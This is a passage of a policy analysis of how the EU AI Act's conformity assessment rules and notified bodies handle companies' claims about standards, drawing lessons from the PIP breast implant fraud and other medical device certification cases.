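If the study found that 20 percent of 400 claims were misapplied, the usual 95 percent margin of error would be:

1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 400) ≈ 0.039

The margin of error is about four percentage points, so the true share would probably lie between 16 and 24 percent. This is precise enough to tell a rare problem from a common one. It is less useful for comparisons, since the margin for a subgroup of 100 claims, such as those from medical companies, would be about eight points. Halving the overall margin would take 1,600 claims. The formula covers only random sampling error, and a poor sampling frame or careless coding could easily cause larger errors.

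Even a low rate of misapplied citations would not mean that buyers are well informed, because a company can correctly cite a standard that requires too little. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, examined five audit reports and ASB 018, a standard for auditing software that analyses DNA samples in US criminal cases. They found many gaps between the outcomes the standard was meant to secure and the audits it allowed. A company that accurately cited one of those audits would count as correct in a study of misapplied citations.

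### Screening claims by software

Reading claims by hand is slow, so an authority or a researcher might want software to pick out the suspicious ones. Suppose that 10 percent of claims are misapplied, and that a tool flags 90 percent of the misapplied claims (its sensitivity) and passes 90 percent of the sound ones (its specificity).

Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims misapply a standard, and a tool flags 90 of them along with 90 of the 900 sound claims. The tool could fairly be described as "90 percent accurate", but only half of its 180 alarms are right. That share depends heavily on how common misapplied standards are. At the same error rates, about 69 percent of the alarms would be right if 20 percent of claims misapplied a standard, but only about 16 percent would be right if 2 percent did.

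In the 10 percent case, an authority that sent a warning letter after every alarm would thus accuse as many innocent companies as guilty ones. The same tool would be very useful for deciding which claims a person should read first, because the reader would have 180 claims to examine instead of 1,000 and would miss only 10 misapplied ones. Fewer false alarms would help more than better detection. With 98 percent specificity and the same sensitivity, five in six alarms would be correct.

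The share of claims the tool flags is also a poor estimate of prevalence until someone corrects it for the tool's errors. In the example, the tool flags 18 percent of claims when only 10 percent are misapplied. A researcher who knows the error rates can recover the true figure by subtracting the false alarm rate from the share flagged, then dividing by the sensitivity minus the false alarm rate: (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.10. Those error rates must come from claims that people have already coded. If the 400-claim study found 80 misapplied claims and the tool caught 72 of them, the estimated sensitivity of 90 percent would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

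## Whether an independent assessor sees the claim under the AI Act

An assessor can correct a misapplied citation only if the company has to submit it. Article 43 of the AI Act determines which high-risk systems go to an outside assessor before sale. For some systems, whether they do depends on what the company itself says about standards.

### The routes in Article 43

| System | Procedure | Outside check before sale? |
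|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8, such as recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking | Internal control (Annex VI) | No |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Internal control or a notified body (Annex VII), as the provider prefers | Only if the provider wants one |
| Biometrics in all other cases | Notified body (Annex VII) | Yes |
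| AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices | The procedure in the product's own law, plus parts of Annex VII | Usually |

Under internal control, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements, and verifies that the design process and post-market monitoring are consistent with that documentation. Jacobs and colleagues, from the German accreditation body, point out that Annex VI has no equivalent of the follow-up audits that a notified body carries out. If a provider misread a standard at launch, there is therefore no follow-up audit at which someone might notice the error.

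In the Act, "biometrics" covers only identifying people at a distance, sorting them into categories by their physical features, and inferring their emotions. It excludes systems that just confirm that a person is who they claim to be. No AI Act assessor will therefore check a claim that misapplies ISO/IEC 30107-3 to a bank's face login, although face login is one of the most common reasons companies need that standard.

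When police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use a biometric system, a market surveillance authority assesses it instead of a notified body, as Zenner (2024) notes in an overview of member states' duties. The authority does not compete for clients as a commercial assessor would, but it also supervises the system after approving it and may be slow to find fault with its own approval.

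Other systems avoid every procedure in the table. A provider may conclude that its Annex III system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. It then has to document that conclusion and register the system, but nobody assesses it. Systems already on sale when the rules begin to apply are also exempt until their design changes significantly. According to the recitals of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 in the Official Journal of the European Union, one unit sold in time is enough to protect later units of the same type and model. A company that sells its first emotion recognition kit in November 2027 could still be selling identical kits in 2029 without any assessment. (For systems that public authorities will use, the exemption ends in August 2030.)

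### How a claim about standards can remove the assessor

Article 43(1) gives biometrics providers a choice of assessment procedure, but Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act shows that a provider must go to a notified body if it has not applied the harmonised standard or has applied only part of it. The provider makes that judgement itself, and nobody reviews it before the sale. If it wrongly concludes that it has applied the standards in full, it also removes the assessor best placed to find the mistake.

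Suppose that by 2030 the Official Journal lists standards for all the Act's requirements on high-risk systems. A company wants to sell software that recognises banned fans at football stadium gates. The company has followed every clause of the relevant standard except one, which requires separate error rates for different age groups, because it had too few pictures of older people. If it records that it applied the standard "in part", a notified body will examine the software and can ask for the training photographs, whereas if it records "in full", it can assess itself, avoid the notified body's fee and start selling sooner.

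The company may have made an honest mistake. It might have worked from a superseded edition, read a "shall" sentence as not applying to stadiums, or missed a restriction in the Official Journal. Where the Commission has published a standard with a restriction, the provider needs a notified body for the restricted part, even if it followed the whole standard.

If EN 18286 is the only listed standard in January 2028, a company with emotion recognition software might argue that it has applied every harmonised standard available and may therefore choose internal control. The Act's wording gives this argument some support, because Article 43(3), the rule for regulated products, expressly requires standards "covering all requirements" for high-risk systems, and Article 43(1) has no such phrase.

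The argument still probably fails. Article 43(1) concerns how a provider demonstrates that its system meets the requirements in Section 2, and EN 18286 covers only one sentence of that section. No listed standard exists for the rest, and the Act requires a notified body where standards do not exist. Under the company's reading, a provider could also avoid the only compulsory outside check for stand-alone AI systems by applying a standard on internal procedures.

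For now, an outsider can spot the mistake fairly easily. Unless the Commission lists more standards or adopts common specifications first, a biometric system that goes on sale in January 2028 needs a notified body, and that body's number must follow the CE marking. Except on systems for police and similar authorities, a marking without a number would be a strong sign that the provider took the wrong route. Once the missing standards are listed, a marking without a number may be lawful, and an outsider would need the company's files to tell whether it applied every clause.

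### What a notified body may demand

A provider that takes the Annex VII route must include in its application the documentation of its quality management system, a list of the AI systems covered by that quality management system, and the technical documentation for each. The provider must also declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, which stops it from applying to several at once and choosing the most lenient assessment.

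The notified body can see the data when its task requires it, remotely if necessary. It can then ask the provider for more evidence or further tests, and it runs its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It can request access to the trained model only after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, and it must give reasons for the request.

These powers are well suited to catching most of the errors that a catalogue search would miss. In the stadium case, the body would see the missing error rates as soon as it compared the test report with the standard. If a company offered an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof of accuracy, the body could ask for the accuracy tests. If the training data do not meet the Act's requirements, the provider must retrain the system before it applies again, which is expensive.

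After issuing the certificate, the body also audits the provider periodically. It may visit the premises where the system is developed, and may retest the system during an audit. The provider must tell the body before making any change that could affect compliance. This partly solves the problem of evidence that describes an older version.

The assessor sees which standards the provider names in its technical documentation, and how it fills the gaps where it has not applied them in full. It doesn't see advertising, which is not among the documents that Annex VII lists. Like the standard for management system auditors, ISO/IEC 17065 requires certifiers to act on misleading references to their certification, but not to look for them. If the stadium company wrote "ISO/IEC 42001 certified software" on its website, the notified body would have no particular reason to read the page, and the claim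 would concern somebody else's certificate.

### Products with their own laws

AI in a regulated product follows the conformity assessment procedure in that product's law. Jacobs and colleagues tabulated every procedure these laws allow for each product category. Most of the laws draw on a common set of modules, lettered A to H. In module A the manufacturer checks everything itself. In module B a notified body examines a specimen, and in module H it audits the manufacturer's whole quality system.

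The table shows eight permissible routes for one class of recreational boat built to harmonised standards, from the manufacturer's own checks to full quality assurance. Annex VII of the AI Act most resembles module H1, which combines an audit of the quality system with an examination of the design. Of the product laws, only those on lifts and cableways offer module H1.

Several common procedures involve no audit of the quality system, which Jacobs and colleagues consider a serious gap for AI. An inspector who examines one pressure valve learns a lot about others of the same type. But when an AI system keeps learning, or nobody can fully predict its behaviour, much depends on how the company responds to changes in performance, and a single inspection can't show that.

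The Commission had proposed making the audit compulsory for these products, but its proposal also deleted the provisions on data access and testing. Jacobs and colleagues warned that, under module H, an assessor could then approve the company's procedures without testing its AI.

The final Article 43(3) avoids both outcomes. It requires an assessment of the quality management system, adds the periodic audits, and keeps the notified body's powers to examine data, run tests and, as a last resort, access the model. The Parliament and the Council signed the regulation nine days before the paper by Jacobs and colleagues appeared, so the paper's main criticism of the procedures was already out of date for products that reach a notified body. Under the new rules, an assessor would have to check both a lift maker's claim to follow EN 18286 and the evidence about the AI in the lift.

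An AI safety component counts as high-risk under the Act only if the law governing the product requires an outside assessment. Jacobs and colleagues found that most custom-made medical devices are exempt from such an assessment, even when they belong to the highest risk class. Software made for one patient could therefore inform a life-or-death treatment decision and still fall outside the Act's high-risk rules. The researchers called for an urgent correction, but the 2026 amendment did not make one.

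The amendment also narrowed the high-risk category. AI that serves only convenience or efficiency is no longer a safety component, unless its failure would endanger somebody. A product that needs an outside assessment solely because of an issue such as radio interference no longer qualifies as high-risk.

Article 43 no longer applies to machinery, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved machinery to another part of the Act's product list. The regulation also requires the Commission to write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law by 2 August 2028. Until machinery law has its own AI standards, a machine that complies with the relevant standards listed under the AI Act gets a presumption of conformity under machinery law. A robot maker may therefore be right to rely on an AI Act standard even though most of the Act doesn't apply to its robot.

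### When product manufacturers can rely on standards instead

Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid the notified body by applying harmonised standards. For example, a manufacturer that follows the toy standards can check its own product, while one that does not must have a specimen examined. If the toy contains high-risk AI, Article 43(3) lets the manufacturer do this check itself only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements in Section 2. EN 18286 covers far less than that, so at present no manufacturer can meet the condition.

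As with biometrics, a false claim to have applied "all relevant harmonised standards" would remove the outside check. The 2026 amendment has made honest mistakes more likely here. It added that manufacturers need not choose an outside assessment "only because the product includes a high-risk AI system" if the product law does not require one. A toy maker could read this as permission to assess itself even while the AI standards are missing. But self-assessment probably still depends on applying the standards, because that condition appears a few lines earlier in the same paragraph and a recital describes manufacturers relying on standards to comply with both laws.

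Jacobs and colleagues discuss an even more generous reading, under which a toy maker that applies the toy standards is not strictly "required" to have an outside assessment. Its AI would then not be high-risk, and none of the requirements would apply. They reject this reading because it would leave the special condition in Article 43(3) without a purpose. The 2026 text supports them, since it refers to the standards option as remaining open for products that contain high-risk AI.

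### Whether the bridge for existing assessors ends too early

The rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. To have enough assessors by then, legislators allowed notified bodies that already work under a product law to assess AI in those products before being designated under the AI Act. According to Recital 18 of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, they may do so for 18 months from 27 July 2026.

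Eighteen months after that date is late January 2028. If the recital is right, existing bodies would lose the power about six months before any manufacturer needs them to use it. They could assess products early for manufacturers that wanted to be ready, but that would be a strange purpose for a transitional rule.

But the operative text, Article 43(3), grants the power without an end date and requires only that these bodies "apply for designation" by 28 January 2028. A recital can help interpret a provision but can't add a time limit that the provision lacks. A body that applies by the deadline can therefore probably keep assessing products while it waits for a decision, including after August 2028.

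Under the new Annex XIV, only bodies designated under the AI Act may carry out its conformity assessments. Read alone, that would rule out using undesignated bodies, but a court would probably treat Article 43(3) as a specific exception. The text also doesn't specify what happens to a body that misses the deadline or whose application fails. A manufacturer that plans to use an undesignated body in the summer of 2028 would be wise to ask when that body applied for designation.

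Fewer existing notified bodies may be able to assess AI systems under the AI Act than it seems. They qualify only if their independence and competence were assessed against certain requirements of the Act as part of their existing notification, including having staff who know the relevant types of AI and the Act's requirements. For example, a body that a ministry approved for lifts ten years ago has probably never had to show that anyone on its staff understands machine learning.

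### How many assessors there are

No organisation appears to have announced its designation as a notified body under the AI Act by early December 2026, so there are probably still none. The Commission's public list of notified bodies would show any designation.

Two companies have come close. BSI (2026) announced on 24 March that the Dutch accreditation council had granted it temporary accreditation to assess all three kinds of biometric system. DEKRA, a German testing company, announced the same month that the Dutch council had also accredited it, making it the first accredited certification body for such systems.

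A company can issue certificates under Article 43 only after a national authority has designated it and the Commission and the other member states have had time to object. Accreditation shortens the objection period from two months to two weeks, but it does not replace designation. BSI's statement that its accreditation "introduces a clear pathway to demonstrate regulatory compliance" fairly describes what the company is working towards. A supplier that had BSI assess its system before BSI was designated, and then advertised "independent conformity assessment under the AI Act", would be misapplying a citation.

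Each member state needs a notifying authority, but not all of these authorities are in place. Under the European Commission's *Article 28*, the authority sets up the procedures for assessing, designating and monitoring conformity assessment bodies. The state may leave the assessment and monitoring to its accreditation body. The authority must keep the people who assess an applicant separate from those who decide on it, and must not sell conformity assessments or commercial consultancy itself.

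The deadline for naming these authorities was 2 August 2025. A week earlier, most states were behind schedule, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act's implementation, counted nine states that had designated both their notifying and market surveillance authorities by 17 June 2026. Twelve had done part of the work and six had done none.

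Germany plans to rely on the authorities that already handle notification in each product sector, unless legislators decide otherwise. *Notification*, a page from the federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the agency will handle notification for radio equipment. This arrangement makes sense for products with a long regulatory history, but stand-alone biometric software has no older product law and so no existing authority to take on the task.

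Designations will be specific, so buyers can check what a body is designated to assess. Annex XIV lists 22 codes: eleven for product laws, three for kinds of biometric system and eight for types of technology, such as systems that process images or those based on generative AI. A body designated only for emotion recognition could not certify the stadium software, however experienced it was. The accreditation standard is less settled. The European accreditors also prefer ISO/IEC 17065 for most of the product procedures, but when Jacobs and colleagues wrote, neither the EU nor any member state had made it binding for Annex VII. For some audits under module H, the accreditors prefer the management system standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, with added requirements for product knowledge. Jacobs and colleagues found these expectations suitable for AI on the whole, so they are more concerned about the procedures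 than about the people who carry them out.

### The expected shortage

Team-NB, the medical device assessors' association, warned of a shortage of assessors before legislators postponed the rules. In October 2025, Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that the association thought the shortage could "massively hinder" the Act. Even with the extra year, Team-NB expected bottlenecks towards the deadline, partly because late standards make each assessment more complex. An assessor that cannot rely on a presumption of conformity has to examine the provider's own solution to each requirement.

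The Commission and legislators have responded mainly by reducing paperwork. A body that seeks designation under both the AI Act and a product law can submit one application and undergo one assessment. A body that already works under several product laws has to apply only once under the AI Act and may reuse documents from its earlier designations. The Commission also plans guidelines on the competence these bodies need and on how to designate them.

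The single application is available only where the product law itself provides for one, and none of these measures provides training for assessors. They should help an experienced medical device body that already employs AI specialists, but do much less for one that has to recruit them. Team-NB's worry about timing is therefore reasonable, especially given how long designation took under the medical device rules.

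If a body applies in March 2027, soon after national procedures open, and the authorities take a year to decide, it would be ready in March 2028. That is about five months before the rules apply to regulated products, and the bridge might let the body start sooner. It is also three months after they apply to biometrics, and the bridge does not cover stand-alone biometric systems. BSI and DEKRA may well be faster because they are already accredited, but two bodies would then have to serve the whole European market.

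A new role for the Commission's AI Office doesn't add capacity either. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 makes the office responsible for outside assessments of certain systems, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those that form part of a very large online platform. The provider applies to the Commission, which must entrust the work to designated notified bodies. This could weaken the objection that companies pick lenient assessors, because the Commission appears to choose them and can withdraw the work immediately. But the provider still pays the body directly, and the arrangement cannot start until bodies have been designated.

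The shortage of notified bodies will also tempt companies to judge too generously whether they have applied standards in full, especially when the wait for a notified body is long. A provider of biometric software that needs a notified body and cannot find one must wait, unless an authority grants a temporary exemption for exceptional reasons such as public security. If standards for the remaining requirements have been listed by then, the provider can instead decide that it has applied them in full and assess itself.

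## What medical devices show about notified bodies

No notified body has a record under the AI Act yet, but notified bodies have assessed medical devices since the 1990s under similarly structured laws, with manufacturers also choosing and paying their assessors. Judges, regulators and journalists have investigated whether these assessors find faults. The fullest evidence concerns Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant maker that critics of notified bodies often cite. PIP sold its implants in dozens of countries with valid certificates from TÜV Rheinland.

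### What PIP declared and what it used

PIP's product file named one filling for its silicone implants, NuSil MED3-6300, a two-part gel formulated for medical use. The company mostly used its own gel instead. According to *Situation update on checking procedures performed by the health authorities* (2012), a report on the affair by the French device regulator Afssaps, at least 90 percent of this gel was a chemically inactive silicone oil and about 8 percent was a second oil. The remaining 1 or 2 percent was a mixture sold for protecting electronic components. The suppliers did not intend any of these materials for medical use, and PIP had no written procedure for mixing them. From the second half of 2007, PIP also left out a shell layer that reduces the risk of gel seeping through.

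PIP switched from NuSil to its own gel to save money. *The great French breast implant scandal* (Sage, Huet and Rosnoblet, 2012), a Reuters report that draws on police transcripts, states that NuSil cost about €35 a litre and PIP's gel about €5. An average implant held a third of a litre, so the switch saved €9.90 per implant, which French surgeons bought for about €300. Investigators estimated that PIP saved nearly €1.2 million in 2009 alone.

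PIP's certificate was genuine, but it covered a different product from the one on sale. The company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that about three-quarters of the implants contained the cheaper gel. The criminal investigation dated the gel's use from October 2002, although Mas also said he had hidden materials from auditors since 1997.

### What TÜV Rheinland examined

TÜV Rheinland audited PIP's quality system from 1997. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class in 2003, TÜV Rheinland also had to approve the design. PIP submitted its design file on 25 February 2004 and received the certificate 19 days later, on 15 March.

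Afssaps lists 13 audits of PIP between October 1996 and January 2010. The first was a preliminary visit with no recorded conclusion, and the other 12 ended favourably. The last finished seven weeks before French inspectors uncovered the fraud. PIP's purchasing manager told police that she was "close to tears" when the company passed.

Auditors usually announced their visits about ten days ahead. Before each visit, workers cleared away the containers of industrial silicone and prepared a doctored set of documents. Managers gave all instructions about the visits orally. PIP also deleted records of its unauthorised gel purchases from the purchasing database.

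However, PIP did not falsify the records of its NuSil purchases. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of France's highest civil court, reports that these purchases fell abruptly from 2002. In 2004 PIP bought no NuSil, yet it made about 20,000 silicone implants that year. At the average filling, those implants needed some 6,600 litres of gel.

Even after so much litigation, it is not entirely clear how much of this TÜV Rheinland saw. The German courts worked on the basis that it made eight announced visits between 1998 and 2008 and never inspected business records or had the implants examined. The French courts found that its auditors had checked the purchasing department and looked at orders for raw materials. If the French courts are right, the auditors saw the evidence but did not compare it with the number of implants.

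### Who found the substitution

Surgeons and an anonymous informant set off the inspection that exposed PIP. In July 2008 a surgeon in Marseille reported an implant that had ruptured after eight months. The surgeon emailed Afssaps that November, wrote again in October 2009, and received an answer in March 2010. Meanwhile somebody had photographed containers at PIP that had not come from NuSil, and one of the agency's outside experts forwarded the pictures in November 2009.

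Two officials arrived at the factory on 16 March 2010. They had given five days' notice because the inspection department did not yet suspect fraud. But the inspector had received one of the photographs the day before. They noticed nothing abnormal on the first day. The next morning they went to the production site without telling PIP and found six empty containers of industrial silicone along an outside wall.

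The official statistics had given little sign of a problem with PIP's silicone implants. By the end of 2009, health professionals had reported ruptures in 0.11 percent of those sold in France, compared with 0.12 percent for a competitor, Sebbin. Once the scandal was public, surgeons reported far more ruptures, including many from 2008 and 2009, and PIP's figure rose to 1.03 percent by the end of 2011.

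This is evidence against preferring checks after sale to checks before it. Afssaps could inspect factories, test products and halt sales, but it took about 20 months to act after the first of a named surgeon's written complaints. Mediapart obtained an internal report which concluded that the agency could have withdrawn the implants in 2007 or 2008. Afssaps also inspected PIP in June 2001, found only NuSil gel, and did not return for almost nine years.

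### The Schmitt ruling

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that it used the wrong silicone. Two German courts rejected her claim. When she appealed again, Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court what the 1993 medical devices directive required of a notified body.

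In its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or inspect business records. The directive permitted all of these, and several parties argued that each body was free to choose whether to use them.

The judges accepted this only in part. The directive also required a notified body to suspend, withdraw or restrict a certificate if the manufacturer no longer met the requirements. They reasoned that this obligation would be a "dead letter" if a body were allowed to do nothing when there was evidence that a device might not comply. They concluded that a notified body must be alert and, once such evidence exists, must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its duties.

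According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The Court of Justice delivers its judgment in the case* (2017), notified bodies take part in the procedure to protect the people who receive the devices, but national law decides when those people can claim damages. The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017.

Under the ruling, a notified body has to look harder only when it has evidence of a problem, but a body that checks little will rarely have such evidence. *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections*, an article in the trade journal Medtech Insight, described the judgment as raising more questions than it answered.

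### The French judgments

French courts had to decide what counts as evidence. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it in 2015, and the Cour de cassation quashed that decision in 2018. In February 2021 the Aix court found against the company in a second group of claims, the first time an appeal court had done so, according to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021). The Paris appeal court reached the same conclusion three months later.

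The Aix judges found that the missing purchases called for a surprise visit, because making 20,000 implants without buying any of the only authorised gel was an obvious anomaly. They added that the auditors could simply have asked NuSil how much gel it had delivered.

The Paris judges looked at more of the audit history, which the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023) sets out. Auditors, mostly from TÜV Rheinland's French sister company, had repeatedly recorded serious deviations in sterilisation and complaint handling, but they played these down in their reports and recommended that PIP keep its certificate. The court also found that the sister company had grown steadily closer to PIP and had even been managing PIP's commercial relationship with the notified body.

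On 25 May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the findings of fault in both cases but overturned parts of the judgments on when TÜV Rheinland's responsibility began. The Aix court had held it responsible for everything since April 2001, before the fraud began. The Paris court had held it responsible only from September 2006, although it had found that the purchasing records justified a surprise visit earlier. The Aix case went to an appeal court in Lyon to decide what TÜV Rheinland owes. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) cites two further rulings from 2024 on the certifier's liability.

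In February 2023, almost 13 years after the implants left the market, the Aix court awarded 13 women between €7,000 and just over €37,000 each, their lawyers told Reuters (*Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims*, 2023).

In the Aix case, TÜV Rheinland defended itself by citing the standards for auditors and quality systems, including ISO/IEC 17021. It argued that they called only for periodic audits and sampling unless a body knew of signs of non-conformity. The Cour de cassation did not dispute that sampling was the normal method, but held that there were such signs in records the auditors admitted having checked. An assessor can therefore be negligent even if it follows its own standard.

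### Whether PIP was too good a fraud to catch

In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland calls itself a victim of a large and "particularly sophisticated" fraud. The criminal courts agreed that PIP, the manufacturer, had defrauded the company. TÜV Rheinland adds that its job was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test the finished implants.

This is a fair defence of document review. PIP's design file named the correct gel. Even an expert assessor could have compared every line of the file with every applicable standard and found nothing wrong with the filling, because PIP lied about what happened in the factory.

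It is much weaker as a defence of the audits, because PIP hid only half of its purchases. Anyone who compared the litres of silicone it bought openly with the number of implants it made could have detected the fraud. TÜV Rheinland replied that this comparison was harder than it sounds, because auditors would have had to pick out one gel among several that PIP bought from NuSil, separate silicone implants from other products, and allow for stocks and cancelled orders. Those difficulties might excuse missing a shortfall of 10 or 20 percent, but hardly a year with no purchases.

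Afssaps doubted that even a surprise inspection would have exposed such a well-organised fraud. The Paris court concluded that a surprise visit in September 2006 would have exposed it, since PIP took no particular care to hide its materials or orders except during audits. The court's view seems better founded because it could draw on the criminal investigation. Afssaps wrote its report in early 2012 from archived documents, and also had to account for its own inspection record.

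PIP is also limited evidence for either side because the company hid the facts from its assessors. A company that misapplies a citation usually does so in plain sight, on its website or in its technical file. To find out how well assessors catch a fault that is written in the file, somebody has to give them a file that contains one.

### The metal hip and the fruit net

In 2012 journalists from the *BMJ* and *The Daily Telegraph* invented a Chinese manufacturer and a metal-on-metal hip replacement, the Changi TMH, modelled on a product that its maker had recalled in 2010. Medindia reports that their dossier openly described tests in which the hip released potentially toxic levels of metal ions into the body.

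The reporters approached 14 of the 78 notified bodies then working on medical devices. According to Medical Xpress (2012), some were prepared to leave out crucial tests, and only a few said they would insist on a clinical study. A Slovak body, EVPU, offered to "cross the line" and give the company advice, which the rules forbade. Newcastle University's summary, *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*, mentions provisional approval in Slovakia and in the Czech Republic, where a representative said they were on the side of the manufacturer and not the patients. One body's fee depended on whether the hip passed. *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012) describes an organisation in a Seoul office block that discussed obtaining a European certificate for the same hip.

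Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business* reports that SGS, a large inspection company, said its later technical review would have caught the flaw. ITC, another of the notified bodies, said it had complied with the law. The Hungarian Government announced that its investigators had found no certificate, contract or offer from the notified bodies in Hungary.

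The evidence is limited because the reporters mostly dealt with people whose job was to win customers, nobody issued a final certificate, and 14 bodies chosen by journalists are not a random sample. SGS might well have rejected the hip in the end.

Jet Schouten, a Dutch television reporter, later ran a cruder test. She wrote a dossier that presented the plastic net from a bag of mandarins as a surgical mesh for women with pelvic organ prolapse, and three notified bodies responded favourably. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists reported this in 2018 as part of its Implant Files investigation. The net never received a certificate either, so the test is better evidence of how eagerly the bodies competed for work than of how they would have conducted a full assessment.

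Even so, both tests are closer than PIP to the problem of misapplied citations, and in one respect they are more worrying. PIP's auditors missed something the company was hiding, but the fault in the hip dossier was visible and several bodies still gave an encouraging answer. A company that wanted its reading of a standard confirmed could have kept approaching bodies until one agreed.

### Joint assessments, surprise audits and the 2017 regulation

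At the time of the PIP case, each country supervised its own notified bodies, and manufacturers could use a body from any country. A lenient authority could therefore affect patients throughout the EU. TÜV Rheinland never sent its annual reports on PIP to Afssaps, because the directive did not require it.

In 2013, without waiting for a new law, the Commission required joint assessments, in which experts from the Commission and other member states accompany the national authority when it examines a notified body. It also recommended that notified bodies visit every manufacturer unannounced at least once every three years, take a recently made device, and compare purchases of critical materials with the number of finished products, a comparison nobody had made at PIP.

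As a result of joint assessments, some notified bodies lost part of their scope or gave up their designation, and the number of bodies fell from about 80 in 2012 to fewer than 60 by the end of the decade. It is hard to say how many of those that left were careless, since a small but competent body may also have decided that the extra scrutiny was not worth the cost.

The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices turned much of this into binding law and required every notified body to apply for designation again. It settles the question Schmitt left open by requiring a surprise audit at least once every five years, with tests on a sample of devices. For the highest risk class, assessors must also test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that their quantities match the quantities of finished devices. A lead auditor may normally audit the same manufacturer for only three years in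 a row, which might have prevented the closeness the Paris court described. Manufacturers must disclose earlier refusals and withdrawn applications, which makes it riskier to shop around for a notified body.

This led to a shortage of notified bodies. They could apply for designation from November 2017, but the first was designated only in January 2019, and only about 20 had been designated when the regulation began to apply in May 2021. There were 36 by January 2023 and around 50 by 2025. By October 2022 manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates, according to figures the Commission published when it proposed extending the deadlines. Getting a certificate commonly took 13 to 18 months. Legislators postponed the final deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for the others.

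Early surveys of the bodies recorded few refusals, usually for formal reasons such as an incomplete file or a device outside the body's scope. This doesn't show that the new assessors are lenient, because most weak applications probably end in a request for more evidence or a withdrawal long before a refusal. Refusals are therefore a poor measure of how many faults assessors find, but no better one seems to be available. Nobody appears to have tested the new bodies by submitting an application for an invented hip implant.

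In December 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the regulation, so some of these duties may not last.

### How device assessors handle cited standards

Under the old directive, an assessor had to presume that a quality system met the legal requirements if it implemented the relevant harmonised standards. The 2017 regulation has a similar presumption, but by July 2021, two months after the regulation began to apply, the Official Journal had listed only a handful of standards for it. Assessors and manufacturers therefore had to work for some time with standards that did not give this presumption, much as AI providers must now.

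Notified bodies instead relied on the regulation's requirement that manufacturers take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". According to guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national authorities, the newest edition of a standard usually reflects the state of the art, whether or not the Official Journal has listed that edition. For example, IEC 62304, the standard for the life cycle of medical software, carried no presumption of conformity in the new regulation's first years, but a manufacturer that ignored it could expect to have to explain why.

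An assessor who reads "complies with IEC 62304" in a file checks the edition and the coverage, as with any cited standard, and also asks what has changed since that edition and whether the change matters for this device. Manufacturers usually answer with a gap analysis, a table that compares what they did with what the current standard or the law requires. An assessor who reads the table critically should notice a wrong edition or an overstated scope.

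Under this practice, an assessor can treat a standard as close to compulsory even though the Official Journal does not list it, so an outsider cannot look up which documents assessors expect.

The United States handles this more openly. *Notified bodies* (Cohen, 2012) points out that the FDA itself decides whether a company may sell a device, so there is one assessor instead of dozens. The FDA also keeps a public database of the standards it recognises. Each entry names the editions concerned and shows whether the FDA recognises the whole document or only parts of it. A company can file a declaration of conformity to a recognised standard in place of some of the test data. It has to identify any departure from the standard and justify what it did instead. US law specifically prohibits falsifying such a declaration, and the FDA can ask for the underlying data.

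The duty to declare departures from a standard is probably the most useful part for catching misapplied citations. An AI provider that lists a standard as applied "in part" may have omitted a single clause or followed only one. If the provider names each departure, the assessor can check it.

The FDA's list of recognised standards would not have stopped PIP, which would have declared that it used the right gel. The FDA never approved PIP's silicone implants, but that had more to do with its requirement for clinical studies than with recognised standards. Recognising a standard also does not mean endorsing the products that meet it. A company that advertised a device as "FDA-approved" because it met a recognised standard would be making the same kind of mistake as one that treats an EN number as proof of legality.

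### Which lessons carry over to AI

The most useful lesson from PIP for an AI assessor is to compare records that a company keeps for different reasons. A provider may state in its technical documentation that it trained a hiring tool on 400,000 licensed CVs. The licence invoices, storage logs and training logs should be roughly consistent with that number. If the invoices cover only 50,000 CVs, the assessor has found a discrepancy like PIP's year without NuSil purchases. Notified bodies under the AI Act can ask for the data itself, so they start from a stronger position than TÜV Rheinland's auditors did.

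Substitution is easier with software. PIP had to move barrels before each visit, while an AI company can replace the assessed model with a cheaper one in minutes and leave no physical evidence. Detection can be easier too. An assessor can record a digital fingerprint of the model's files and later check it against the files on the company's servers. The assessor can also buy access as an ordinary customer, without telling the company, and rerun some of the original tests.

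Unlike the device regulation, Annex VII of the AI Act does not require surprise audits. The reasoning in Schmitt may fill part of this gap, because it rested on the duty to suspend or withdraw certificates, and Article 44 of the Act imposes a very similar duty. A notified body that found a clear mismatch in a provider's records and did nothing would probably have trouble defending itself, although no court has ruled on this. Its liability to the people harmed would still depend on national law.

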